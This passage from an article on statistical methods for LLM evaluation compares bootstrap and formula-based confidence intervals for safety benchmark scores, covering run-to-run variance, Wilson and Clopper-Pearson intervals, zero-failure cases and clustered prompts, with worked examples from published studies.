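Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, because the central limit theorem applies to any evaluation that has many questions and scores with finite variance. He would use the bootstrap only when the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. This differs from common practice, including OpenAI's evaluation software, which bootstraps standard errors. His conclusion also holds when each prompt has several responses, since the analyst can average the responses to each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages.

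The engineers at Indeed partly agree. In their simulation with 200 inputs and five runs, the normal formula had 94.7% coverage and the bootstrap 95.2%, with practically identical widths. They say the bootstrap can be unnecessary without being inappropriate, and they still recommend it to teams that want a single method, since a new metric or a new way of collecting data may need a new formula, while the resampling code stays the same.

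For a harmful-response rate, Miller's argument for using the formula is stronger. In the 12-of-100 example, the percentile interval is nearly the same as the formula's but takes more computation. The intervals are also close in PersistBench, where Llama 3.3 70B has a rate of 17.5%. The formula gives 12.2% to 22.8%, and the published interval is 12.0% to 23.0%. A reader can check the formula's interval from the rate and the number of prompts, whereas checking a bootstrap usually requires the item-level data. The bootstrap also doesn't correct for a small or badly drawn sample. Miller notes that related questions, such as several about one passage, violate the assumptions of both methods. Both also give a zero-width interval when every prompt has the same result. In PersistBench, Grok-4 failed on all 200 flattery prompts, and its interval runs from 100% to 100%.

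The case for the bootstrap is much stronger when the score isn't an average over items. One common example is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary. In the previous section's data on Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of responses complied with the harmful request and 83.1% were refusals, so about 35% of the non-refusals complied. Another list of prompts would change the number of non-refusals as well as the number of compliant responses, but the formula for a simple rate treats the number of non-refusals as fixed. The bootstrap recomputes both on every resample.

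F1, a common score for judges, has the same difficulty. It combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are failures) with recall (the share of failures that the judge flags). Pulipaka and colleagues compared their judge with a human annotator on 50 responses from the flattery test and found an F1 of 0.82. Their percentages imply 25 failures that both found, 5 that only the judge flagged, 6 that only the human flagged, and 14 responses that both passed. Each item is one response with both labels. Redrawing the 50 items gives an interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.9, which is wide for a judge whose verdicts determine every other number in the benchmark.

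AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it depends on pairs of items. With 12 harmful and 88 safe responses there are 1,056 pairs, but they aren't independent, because each harmful response appears in 88 of them. Treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow. Resampling the 100 items avoids this and also lets the number of harmful responses vary, usually between 6 and 19. If the analyst fitted the predictor on the same items, it also has to be refitted on each resample.

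Nested designs are the other case where Miller's exception applies. A red-team study might try several attack methods on each harmful request, collect a different number of responses for each attack, and have two judges label some of the responses. A formula for the score would need a separate term for each level. With the bootstrap, the analyst redraws the requests, keeps all the attacks, responses and labels that belong to each one, and reruns the scoring code.

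## Why does an interval over random seeds answer a different question?

Researchers often run a benchmark several times with different sampling seeds and report the average score with an interval based on the spread between runs. This seed-level interval estimates how far that average could be from the model's average over many runs on the same prompts. It does not measure how much the score would change with other prompts of the same kind, so it is usually much narrower than an interval from resampling prompts.

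### The variance of a score with repeated responses

Suppose a model answers each of *n* prompts *K* times, and each response counts as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. In Miller's notation, *x*ᵢ is then the long-run harmful-response rate for prompt *i*, and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of a single attempt. Averaging *K* responses leaves *x*ᵢ as it was and divides the variance of the luck by *K*. The average for a randomly chosen prompt therefore has variance Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*, where Var(*x*) is the variance between prompts and E[*σ*²] is the average variance within a prompt. Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides the whole sum by *n*:

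Var(score) = ( Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²] / *K* ) / *n*.

Increasing *K* shrinks only the second term of the sum. If a model always complies with a certain prompt, asking it a hundred more times adds nothing, and the evaluator still doesn't know how the model would respond to prompts outside the benchmark.

Miller calculates how much repeated sampling can reduce variance when prompts vary evenly in difficulty, so that *x* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Var(*x*) is then 1/12, and the variance within a prompt, *x*(1 − *x*), averages 1/6. The total is 1/4 with one response per prompt, and *K* responses reduce it to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of that value. Two responses per prompt remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five ninths, but no number can remove more than two thirds. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited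 repetition would make the interval 42% narrower, the same reduction as using three times as many prompts with one response each.

The gain is smaller when a model responds to most prompts consistently, because the variance within a prompt is zero when the model always refuses or always complies. That variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model complies half the time.

### One hundred prompts and five seeds

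Suppose a model answers 100 prompts under five seeds. Ten prompts produce a harmful response in every run, five do so in two runs each, and the other 85 never do. The harmful-response rates of the five runs are 11%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 13%, and average 12%. Three common calculations give very different intervals around that average.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | What the interval describes |
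|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the five run scores | 0.3 points | 12% ± 0.9 | this model's long-run rate on these 100 prompts |
| All 500 responses pooled | 1.5 points | 12% ± 2.8 | the rate on similar prompts, if the 500 responses had come from 500 different prompts |
| Spread of the 100 prompt averages | 3.1 points | 12% ± 6.0 | this model's rate on all prompts collected in the same way |

The five run scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so the standard error of their mean is 0.71/√5 = 0.32 points. With only five scores, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a seed-level interval of ±0.9 points. According to Indeed's engineers, *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2025) also averages over the inputs in each run and builds an interval from the run scores.

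The pooled interval uses the simple formula from the first section with *n* = 500, which Miller warns against. Generalized accuracy requires dividing Var(*x*) by *n*, but pooling divides it by *nK*, so the interval is too narrow. For benchmark accuracy, the list is fixed and Var(*x*) shouldn't enter the calculation at all, so the interval is too wide.

The item-level interval uses the 100 prompt averages, each of which is 1, 0.4 or 0. Their variance is 0.0945, of which only about 0.003 comes from randomness in the responses. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the interval only from 6.0 points on each side to about 5.9. A single run would have given about 6.4.

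Five runs are also too few to estimate the run-to-run spread well, so the 0.9 in the example is partly due to chance. If the five inconsistent prompts each had a 40% chance of failing, the run scores would typically have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the seed-level interval would extend about 1.4 points on each side.

### Pooled responses in a published evaluation

Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) pooled responses in this way in *Green Shielding*, which studies how the wording of a question changes a model's medical diagnoses. This concerns reliability in ordinary use, not harmful requests. In a pilot study, GPT-4.1-mini answered 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in five runs at temperature 0.7. In their appendix on confidence intervals, they treat each question-run pair as exchangeable, meaning that the order and grouping of the pairs don't matter,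 and bootstrap by resampling the pairs 2,000 times.

With multiple-choice options, the model answered 82.1% of the questions correctly, with a published interval of ±1.1 points. The simple formula gives the same interval if we treat all 4,745 answers (949 questions × 5 runs) as independent. If the model had answered each question identically in all five runs, the correct interval for generalized accuracy would have been ±2.4 points. The correct interval is between ±1.1 and ±2.4 points, depending on how consistent the answers were across runs.

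This hardly affects the main comparison, since accuracy was 22.2 points lower when the model didn't see the options, but it could affect the smaller ones. Adding a sentence that conveyed urgency and anxiety lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 58.7%, and an interval that is too narrow could make a change of that size look established when it isn't. The analyst can compute the correct interval from the existing data by resampling whole questions.

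### How much do responses to the same prompt vary?

The balance between the two kinds of variance differs between models and benchmarks, and safety researchers have started to measure it. Larsen (December 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset under 20 sampling configurations and reports that the share of prompts that changed decision ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B. The abstract describes these changes as moves between refusal and compliance, but the study counts any prompt whose 20 responses received more than one of the labels refuse, partial and comply, so a single partial answer among 19 refusals is enough. The 20 configurations combine five seeds with four temperatures, so the figures don't isolate seed variation. They also depend on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels give 27.3% and Llama 3.1 70B's labels give 32%.

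Larsen's other measure suggests that randomness in the responses doesn't dominate the score, although such figures can give that impression. His Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that received the most common label, and it averages 0.944 for Llama 3.1 8B with Claude as judge. The variance of refusals within a prompt can't exceed one minus the index, so it averages at most 0.056. The model refused 79.3% of the time, so the total variance of a single response is 0.793 × 0.207 = 0.164. At most about a third of the variance is therefore within prompts, and unlimited repetition would narrow an interval for the refusal rate by no more than about a fifth. For Gemma 3 12B the limit is roughly a tenth. The same bound is too loose to be informative for Qwen 3 8B, which refused 92.5% of the time.

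Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt because a single response matches the majority label of all 20 responses for only 92.4% of prompts, and three responses raise the match to 95%. This supports the recommendation for classifying individual prompts, such as finding those a model handles unreliably, but it is a weaker argument for estimating the benchmark score. Single responses miss the majority label in both directions, so a mismatch on 7.6% of prompts doesn't make the score wrong by 7.6 points, and the average over many prompts still estimates the model's rate without bias.

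Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, five in each of 18 categories. AIR-BENCH 2024 is a safety benchmark built from risk categories in regulations and company policies. The models answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate ordinary benchmark practice, and then 100 times at the same temperature. With three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's responses and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples hides large differences in reliability.

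The expected average is the same for three responses as for 100, so the larger sample can't by itself explain a change of this size. A safe response scores 1, one that avoids the request without clearly refusing scores 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scores 0. Under this rule, Gemma's published label shares for 100 responses give a score of about 0.876, which is 0.10 below its score with three. Even if all the variation were due to chance, the standard error of an average over 270 responses would be less than 0.02. Some other difference between the two phases, perhaps in the grading, must account for most of the gap.

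The study's projection that Gemma would fail 19,504 times per 100,000 queries is also less precise than it looks. Pooling the 9,000 responses behind it would suggest an interval of 0.8 percentage points on each side, but those responses come from only 90 prompts. If Gemma's results were consistent on most prompts, the interval for the failure rate on similar prompts would be close to 8 points on each side. Broadwater does bootstrap over prompts to get the intervals for the temperature comparison.

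Repeating a prompt helps find rare failures on it. If a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, the probability of seeing no failure is 94% in three attempts and 13% in 100. Testing whether a persistent user could eventually get a harmful answer therefore requires many attempts at each prompt. The share of prompts with no observed failure can only fall as attempts increase, so it is comparable only between studies that used the same number of attempts.

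### A thirty-question benchmark

On a very short benchmark, scores can vary a lot between runs, and the choice of questions can still add more uncertainty than that. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics questions worth 3.3 points each. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points between seeds. The paper reports this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but a score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges.

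Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such a small set. They call this "bootstrapping", although it collects new responses from the model and doesn't resample the questions. This is good advice for comparing models on those 30 questions, but the gain is limited when generalizing to similar questions. In Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty, the interval for 30 questions is about 18 points on each side with one run, 11 with ten runs and 10.5 with 64, the number DeepSeek used for its published results.

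Results on newer questions support this. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers, did markedly worse on the 2025 edition of the same competition, and they compare this with earlier cases of overfitting to a test set. Running the 2024 questions with more seeds couldn't have revealed that drop.

### Setting the temperature to zero

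Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most probable next word. The responses then hardly vary, and the seed-level interval shrinks almost to nothing. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because doing so can turn variance within prompts into variance between prompts, which repeated runs can't reduce.

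His example is a set of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. The variance between questions therefore rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, so the item-level interval is equally wide, but at temperature 0 more responses to each question can't narrow it. Setting the temperature to 0 can also bias the score. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, the average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

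Temperature 0 is the right setting for testing a product that will run at temperature 0, but the responses may still vary a little. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label accounted for an average of 95.1% of a prompt's responses at temperature 0, compared with 89.6% at temperature 1. He suggests that small differences in GPU arithmetic may cause the variation at temperature 0.

### When seeds are the right unit

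A seed-level interval is correct for claims about benchmark accuracy. For example, if a model's rate on the same 100 prompts goes from 12% to 14% after an update, the interval helps show whether the change exceeds the normal variation between runs.

Claims about a training method require seeds that vary the training run. Suppose a team reports that its new safety training lowers the harmful-response rate. If the team trained one model and sampled it five times, the spread of the scores describes only that model. A second training run might produce a model that refuses more or less often. Estimating this variation requires training several models and treating each one as a single observation. If five separately trained models had rates of 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%, the standard error of their average would be 1.4 points, and the 95% interval would extend 3.9 points on each side. Sampling more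 responses from each model would not replace training more models.

In the mathematics study, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains of several recent methods over their common starting model fell within that model's variation between sampling seeds. This undermines the claims for the published models, but it doesn't measure how much each method's results would vary if someone trained the models again.

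An interval over training seeds comes from testing several trained models on the same prompts, so it applies only to those prompts. To support a claim about the method on other, similar prompts, the analyst has to let both the models and the prompts vary.

### Resampling runs as well as prompts

In Indeed's simulation, a nested bootstrap, which redraws prompts and then responses within each drawn prompt, gave intervals that were too wide because it adds response noise that the prompt averages already contain. In the variance formula, the original averages contribute E[*σ*²]/*K* of response noise, and redrawing the responses adds (*K* − 1)/*K*² times E[*σ*²]. With five responses per prompt, the total is 0.36 times E[*σ*²] instead of the correct 0.20. Nearly all the variance in the simulation was within inputs, and the formula predicts an average interval width of 7.8 points, against 6.0 for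 resampling whole inputs. The simulated widths were 7.8 and 5.9. In the 100-prompt example the difference is negligible, at 6.1 points on each side against 6.0.

Resampling runs makes sense when each run affects all prompts together. Sampling seeds don't normally do this, because a seed's effect on one prompt is unrelated to its effect on the next. Training runs do, since a model that is unusually compliant after training will tend to be compliant across the list. Responses from several trained models to the same prompts form a grid, with models as rows and prompts as columns. The analyst can resample rows and columns separately and recompute the average over the cells where they meet. Adding the variance of an average over models to the variance of the same average over prompts gives a similar result. For example, if the standard error were 1.4 points over training runs and 3.0 over prompts,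 the combined standard error would be about 3.3. Both methods give slightly too wide an interval because they count some of the noise in individual cells twice.

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. Herbert Clark described it in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers would give a list of words to a group of participants, find a difference between two kinds of word, and show statistically that other participants would probably produce the same difference. They then wrote as if the result held for the language as a whole, although they had never tested whether it would hold for other words. Clark's remedy was to compute one test statistic across participants, *F*₁, and another across words, *F*₂, and to combine them as

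min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

Min *F*′ is always below the smaller of *F*₁ and *F*₂, so high reliability across participants can't compensate for a weak result across words. If *F*₁ is 100 and *F*₂ is 4, min *F*′ is about 3.8. Trained models correspond closely to Clark's participants and prompts to his words, so reporting an interval over seeds alone repeats the mistake he criticized.

### Mixed models

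The mixed models that NIST proposes estimate both kinds of variance in one step. In a minimal version for one model and one safety benchmark, the log-odds of a harmful response to prompt *i* is

*β* + *u*ᵢ.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a harmful response divided by the chance of a safe one. *β* is the log-odds for a typical prompt, and *u*ᵢ is how far prompt *i* differs from that value. The analyst assumes that the *u*ᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *τ*². Software finds the values of *β* and *τ* that make the observed labels most probable. A large *τ* means that prompts differ greatly. Any variation in the labels that *β* and *u*ᵢ don't explain is randomness in the responses.

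The same fitted model gives both kinds of accuracy. The benchmark rate is the average of the estimated probabilities for the listed prompts, and the rate for prompts in general is the average over the whole bell curve. NIST's mixed models also estimate each item's difficulty, which helps evaluators find prompts that contribute little or may contain errors.

The bell curve may suit a mathematics test better than a safety benchmark. In the 100-prompt example, 85 prompts never fail and ten always do, with few in between. A bell curve fits such data poorly, and the estimated rate for new prompts could depend heavily on the assumed shape. Resampling whole prompts doesn't assume a shape, so it is the safer choice for a single language model with the same number of responses to every prompt. Mixed models are more attractive when many language models answer the same prompts or when the number of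 responses varies.

### More prompts or more responses?

When the total number of responses is fixed, new prompts with one response each give the best estimate of generalized accuracy. The table shows the interval for three ways of dividing 500 responses among prompts. One column uses the variances from the 100-prompt example, and the other uses Miller's evenly spread difficulty.

| 500 responses | Mostly consistent prompts | Evenly spread difficulty |
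|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 5 responses each | ± 6.0 points | ± 6.7 points |
| 250 prompts, 2 responses each | ± 3.9 points | ± 5.1 points |
| 500 prompts, 1 response each | ± 2.9 points | ± 4.4 points |

New prompts usually cost more than new responses, because someone has to write and check them. If each prompt costs *c*ₚ to prepare and each response costs *c*ᵣ to generate and judge, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

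*K* = √( (*c*ₚ / *c*ᵣ) × (E[*σ*²] / Var(*x*)) ).

In the 100-prompt example, E[*σ*²]/Var(*x*) is about 0.16, so if a new prompt costs as much as 100 responses, the best number of responses per prompt is four. If prompt difficulty is evenly spread, the ratio is 2, and the best number at the same costs is 14. If suitable prompts already exist and cost almost nothing to add, the rule gives one response per prompt.

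Broadwater estimated that generating and judging 50 responses to each of 225 prompts costs about $0.95 per model. Many responses are affordable at that price, but they barely narrow the interval. In the 100-prompt example, going from five to 50 responses per prompt would narrow it only from 6.0 to 5.9 points on each side, because the number of prompts is then the main limit on precision.

To apply the rule, evaluators need an estimate of how consistent the model is. Indeed's engineers measure this with the intraclass correlation *ρ*, the share of a single response's variance that comes from differences between prompts. Sampling *K* responses per prompt instead of one multiplies the width of the interval by √((1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)/*K*), which never falls below √*ρ*. In the 100-prompt example, *ρ* is about 0.86, so five responses per prompt make the interval 6% narrower.

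The engineers also estimated *ρ* on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, for the gain in accuracy from asking a model to think step by step. On mathematics questions, *ρ* ranged from 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B. Five runs cut the interval's width by more than half for Qwen and by 3% for Gemma. These figures are for a difference between two prompting styles, so they can't be used as the *ρ* of a refusal rate. Indeed recommends starting with three or five responses per prompt, estimating *ρ* from them, and then deciding whether more are worth collecting.

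## When is a bootstrap interval too narrow?

An item-level bootstrap resamples existing results, so it can't produce an outcome missing from them. If a model gave no harmful response to any of 100 prompts, every resample will also have a rate of zero. The bootstrap also treats each prompt as separate evidence, even when ten prompts reword one request. Safety benchmarks have both problems because well-trained models rarely respond harmfully and the prompt lists contain many near-copies.

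### Coverage on short lists

In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage on simulated benchmarks, where they could set the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They then computed intervals by several methods, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

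On small datasets, intervals from the normal formula and the percentile bootstrap contained the true rate much less often than they should have, and their coverage approached the stated level only as the datasets grew. The Wilson interval did well at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an older exact method, was wider than necessary.

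The paper plots these results without printing the coverage figures, but a calculation shows how far coverage falls short. When all true rates are equally likely, every count of successes from 0 to *N* is equally likely. Counts of 0 and *N* give intervals of zero width, which miss the true rate. Coverage therefore can't exceed 1 − 2/(*N* + 1), which is 50% for three questions, 82% for ten, 94% for 30 and 98% for 100. Intervals from other counts sometimes miss too, so with ten questions, a nominal 95% interval covers the true rate about 77% of the time with the normal formula and 78% with the bootstrap.

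The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because its prior was the same distribution the simulation used to draw the true rates, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues instead drew the rates from much narrower distributions, centred on 17%, 50% and 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest datasets, though the problem faded quickly with more data. The Wilson interval does not depend on any assumption about how the true rates are distributed, so its good result is more persuasive.

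### Three better formulas

All three intervals need only the number of harmful responses, *k*, and the number of prompts, *n*, with one response per prompt. Write *p* for *k*/*n* and *z* for 1.96. The Wilson interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

The Wilson interval contains the true rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate *p*, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of *p*. Its centre is slightly closer to 50% than *p* is, roughly where *p* would be if the evaluators had seen two more harmful responses and two more safe ones.

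The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate at which *k* or fewer harmful responses would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would. The lower end equals the 2.5th percentile of the Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, and the upper end equals the 97.5th percentile of the Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution. This interval always has at least 95% coverage when the prompts are independent.

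The Bayesian, or Beta-Bernoulli, interval starts from a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible before the test. After the test, the distribution over rates is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

For the earlier case of 12 harmful responses to 100 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 6.4% to 20.0%. This is close to the Wilson and bootstrap intervals, so the choice of method matters little when the harmful response rate is 12%.

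### How the true rate changes the result

Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform spread of true rates, but harmful-response rates in safety testing tend to be close to zero. The table gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals at five fixed true rates, calculated from the binomial distribution for a benchmark of 100 independent prompts.

| True harmful-response rate | Normal formula | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
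|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 63% | 92% |
| 2% | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| 5% | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| 10% | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 94% |

At 100 prompts, zero-width intervals reduce coverage by only two points when true rates are spread uniformly, but the loss depends heavily on the true rate. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of such benchmarks would contain no harmful response, and the bootstrap interval for each of them would be 0% to 0%. At a rate near 50%, the bootstrap is fine at the same size. The uniform spread therefore understates the problem for safety scores on benchmarks of this length.

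The 96% coverage in the table for a 5% rate is also partly luck. If a model gives two harmful responses, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to exactly 5%, so it contains a true rate of 5.0% but not 5.1%. At a true rate of 5.1%, coverage falls to 88%. An evaluator can't know which side of such a jump the true rate is on.

Two simulation studies with other assumptions had similar results. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated true rates from 50% to 95% and sample sizes from 10 to 250. Coverage of the normal formula was often below 90%, and sometimes 60% or less, when the true rate was high and the sample had fewer than 50 cases. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage when the true rate was 95%. BCa intervals improved coverage, but not enough when the sample was small and the true rate was high.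 Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

The shortfall can be worse than Bowyer and colleagues found. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) covers evaluations of computer-use agents, which commonly run each task configuration only three times. Its simulation took true success rates from real evaluation data, in which configurations tend to succeed or fail nearly always. With three runs, the normal formula's interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, half as often as it would if the true rates were spread uniformly. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%.

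### Scores without a simple formula

Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for scores like F1, where the case for the bootstrap was strongest. Bowyer and colleagues found this for F1 in general. In Anglin's simulations, 10% of the texts belonged to the category the classifier had to find, and with 30 to 100 texts the bootstrap's coverage rarely reached even 90%. The same conditions apply when a judge looks for rare harmful responses in a small validation set.

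Anglin proposes adding four imaginary items before resampling: one failure that the judge flags, one that it misses, one safe response that it flags and one that it passes. In her simulations this brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that also adds one to each of the four counts, then draws thousands of plausible sets of proportions from the resulting distribution and computes F1 for each. Either method is easy to apply to the four counts, which a validation study should publish anyway.

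### No harmful responses in a hundred prompts

Safety tests often find no failures, and the bootstrap is then useless because every resample also has no failures and the interval has zero width. The table gives each method's upper limit on the true harmful-response rate when none of *n* prompts produced a harmful response.

| Method | Upper limit for 0 out of *n* | 0 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula, percentile bootstrap | 0 | 0% |
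| Wilson | *z*² / (*n* + *z*²) | 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*) | 3.6% |
| Uniform prior | 1 − 0.025^(1/(*n* + 1)) | 3.6% |
| Rule of three (one-sided) | 3 / *n* | 3% |

If the true rate of unsafe responses is *p*, the probability of 100 safe responses in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 3.6%, the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 2.5%. The rule of three uses 5% instead because it puts all the error on one side. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

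The one-sided limit suits a zero count better than the others, because a rate can't be below zero and only its upper limit is uncertain. The two-sided 3.6% is really an upper limit with 97.5% confidence. Either figure is defensible if the evaluator states which one it is. The equal-tailed Bayesian interval starts at 0.03%, so it excludes a rate of exactly zero even though the count is zero. Reporting the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, which runs from 0% to 2.9%, avoids this.

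Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. If that means no failures in 100 prompts, their true failure rates on similar prompts could still be around 3%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark for formatting errors in generated text, uses Wilson intervals for the same reason. For 180 passes out of 180, the normal formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson gives 97.9% to 100%.

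Published papers still contain bootstrap intervals of zero width. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar et al., 2026) tested whether five models protect a renter from housing scams in scripted conversations. Qwen 2.5 7B never intervened in 240 scam conversations, so the bootstrap interval for its intervention rate is 0.0% to 0.0%. If the 240 conversations were independent, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be 1.5%. But they come from 20 scenarios with 12 conversations each. If the conversations within a scenario always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 20 and the upper limit would be 17%.

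Anglin's imaginary items also give the bootstrap interval a non-zero width in this case. With one harmful and one safe response added to 100 safe ones, the percentile interval is 0% to 2.9%.

### The share of prompts that ever fail

Evaluators who try each prompt many times may report the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response. This score needs care even without an interval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a model's published safety card for which evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported the result per prompt. Readers can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users of the model would experience.

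Resampling whole prompts works for this score as long as the number of attempts per prompt stays the same, because each prompt then has a single yes-or-no result. Redrawing the responses within each prompt doesn't work. Suppose that every prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful response on each attempt, and that the model answers each prompt 100 times. The probability that a prompt fails at least once is

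1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

A bootstrap that resamples responses draws 100 times, with replacement, from the prompt's 100 recorded responses. If *k* of those were harmful, the probability that the resampled set contains at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − *k*/100)^100. The table shows both steps for a prompt.

| Harmful responses observed (*k*) | Share of prompts | Chance of a failure after redrawing | Contribution |
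|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0% | 0.0 points |
| 1 | 37.0% | 63.4% | 23.4 points |
| 2 | 18.5% | 86.7% | 16.0 points |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | about 96% | 7.6 points |

The contributions add up to 47%, well below the true 63%. Redrawing can never add a failure to a prompt with no observed failures, but it drops a prompt's only observed failure more than a third of the time. With 100 prompts, a nested bootstrap would typically give an interval of about 37% to 57%, which excludes the true value. The relative error is similar for rarer failures. If each attempt fails 0.1% of the time, the true share is 9.5% and the average across redraws is 6.1%.

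The same thing happens to other scores that depend on the most extreme response, such as the worst rating a prompt received. Redrawing the observed responses can make such a score less extreme, but never more extreme than what the evaluators saw.

### Prompts that come in groups

So far the prompts have been independent, but benchmark authors often write prompts from templates, for example by putting 20 different crimes into one sentence pattern. A cluster is a group of items that share a source, template or topic and so tend to pass or fail together. Repeated responses to one prompt are the simplest kind of cluster, which is why the earlier sections kept them together when resampling.

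Miller's clustered standard error corrects the simple one for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) ).

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If two items from one template both score above average, or both below, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a template are unrelated, the products cancel out and the simple standard error remains.

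Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts, ten from each of 50 templates. The model responds harmfully to all ten prompts from six templates and to none from the other 44. The harmful-response rate is 12%, and the simple standard error is 1.5 points. The standard error clustered by template is 4.6 points, the same as for 50 independent prompts, because the other nine prompts in each template added no information.

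Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. The last column shows how many independent questions would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / simple SE | Equivalent independent questions |
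|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but measures a model's score more precisely. These ratios depend on the size of the clusters and on how similar the results within each cluster are, so they can't be applied to a safety benchmark.

A standard approximation expresses this dependence. If clusters contain *m* items each and the results within a cluster have correlation *ρ*, the effective sample size is

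*n*(eff) = *n* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* ).

The denominator is called the design effect. For 500 prompts from 50 templates with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 91 independent ones. At a harmful-response rate of 12%, the 95% interval widens from 2.8 points on each side to 6.7. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, where the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

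A model that never fails provides no information about how its failures would cluster. The clustered standard error is zero, like the simple one, so the evaluator has to assume a correlation. With 0 harmful responses to 500 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 0.7% if the prompts are independent, but 4.0% with the 91 effective prompts from the example. Substituting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes, but it is much more accurate than treating 50 templates as 500 separate tests.

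### Near-duplicates in safety prompt sets

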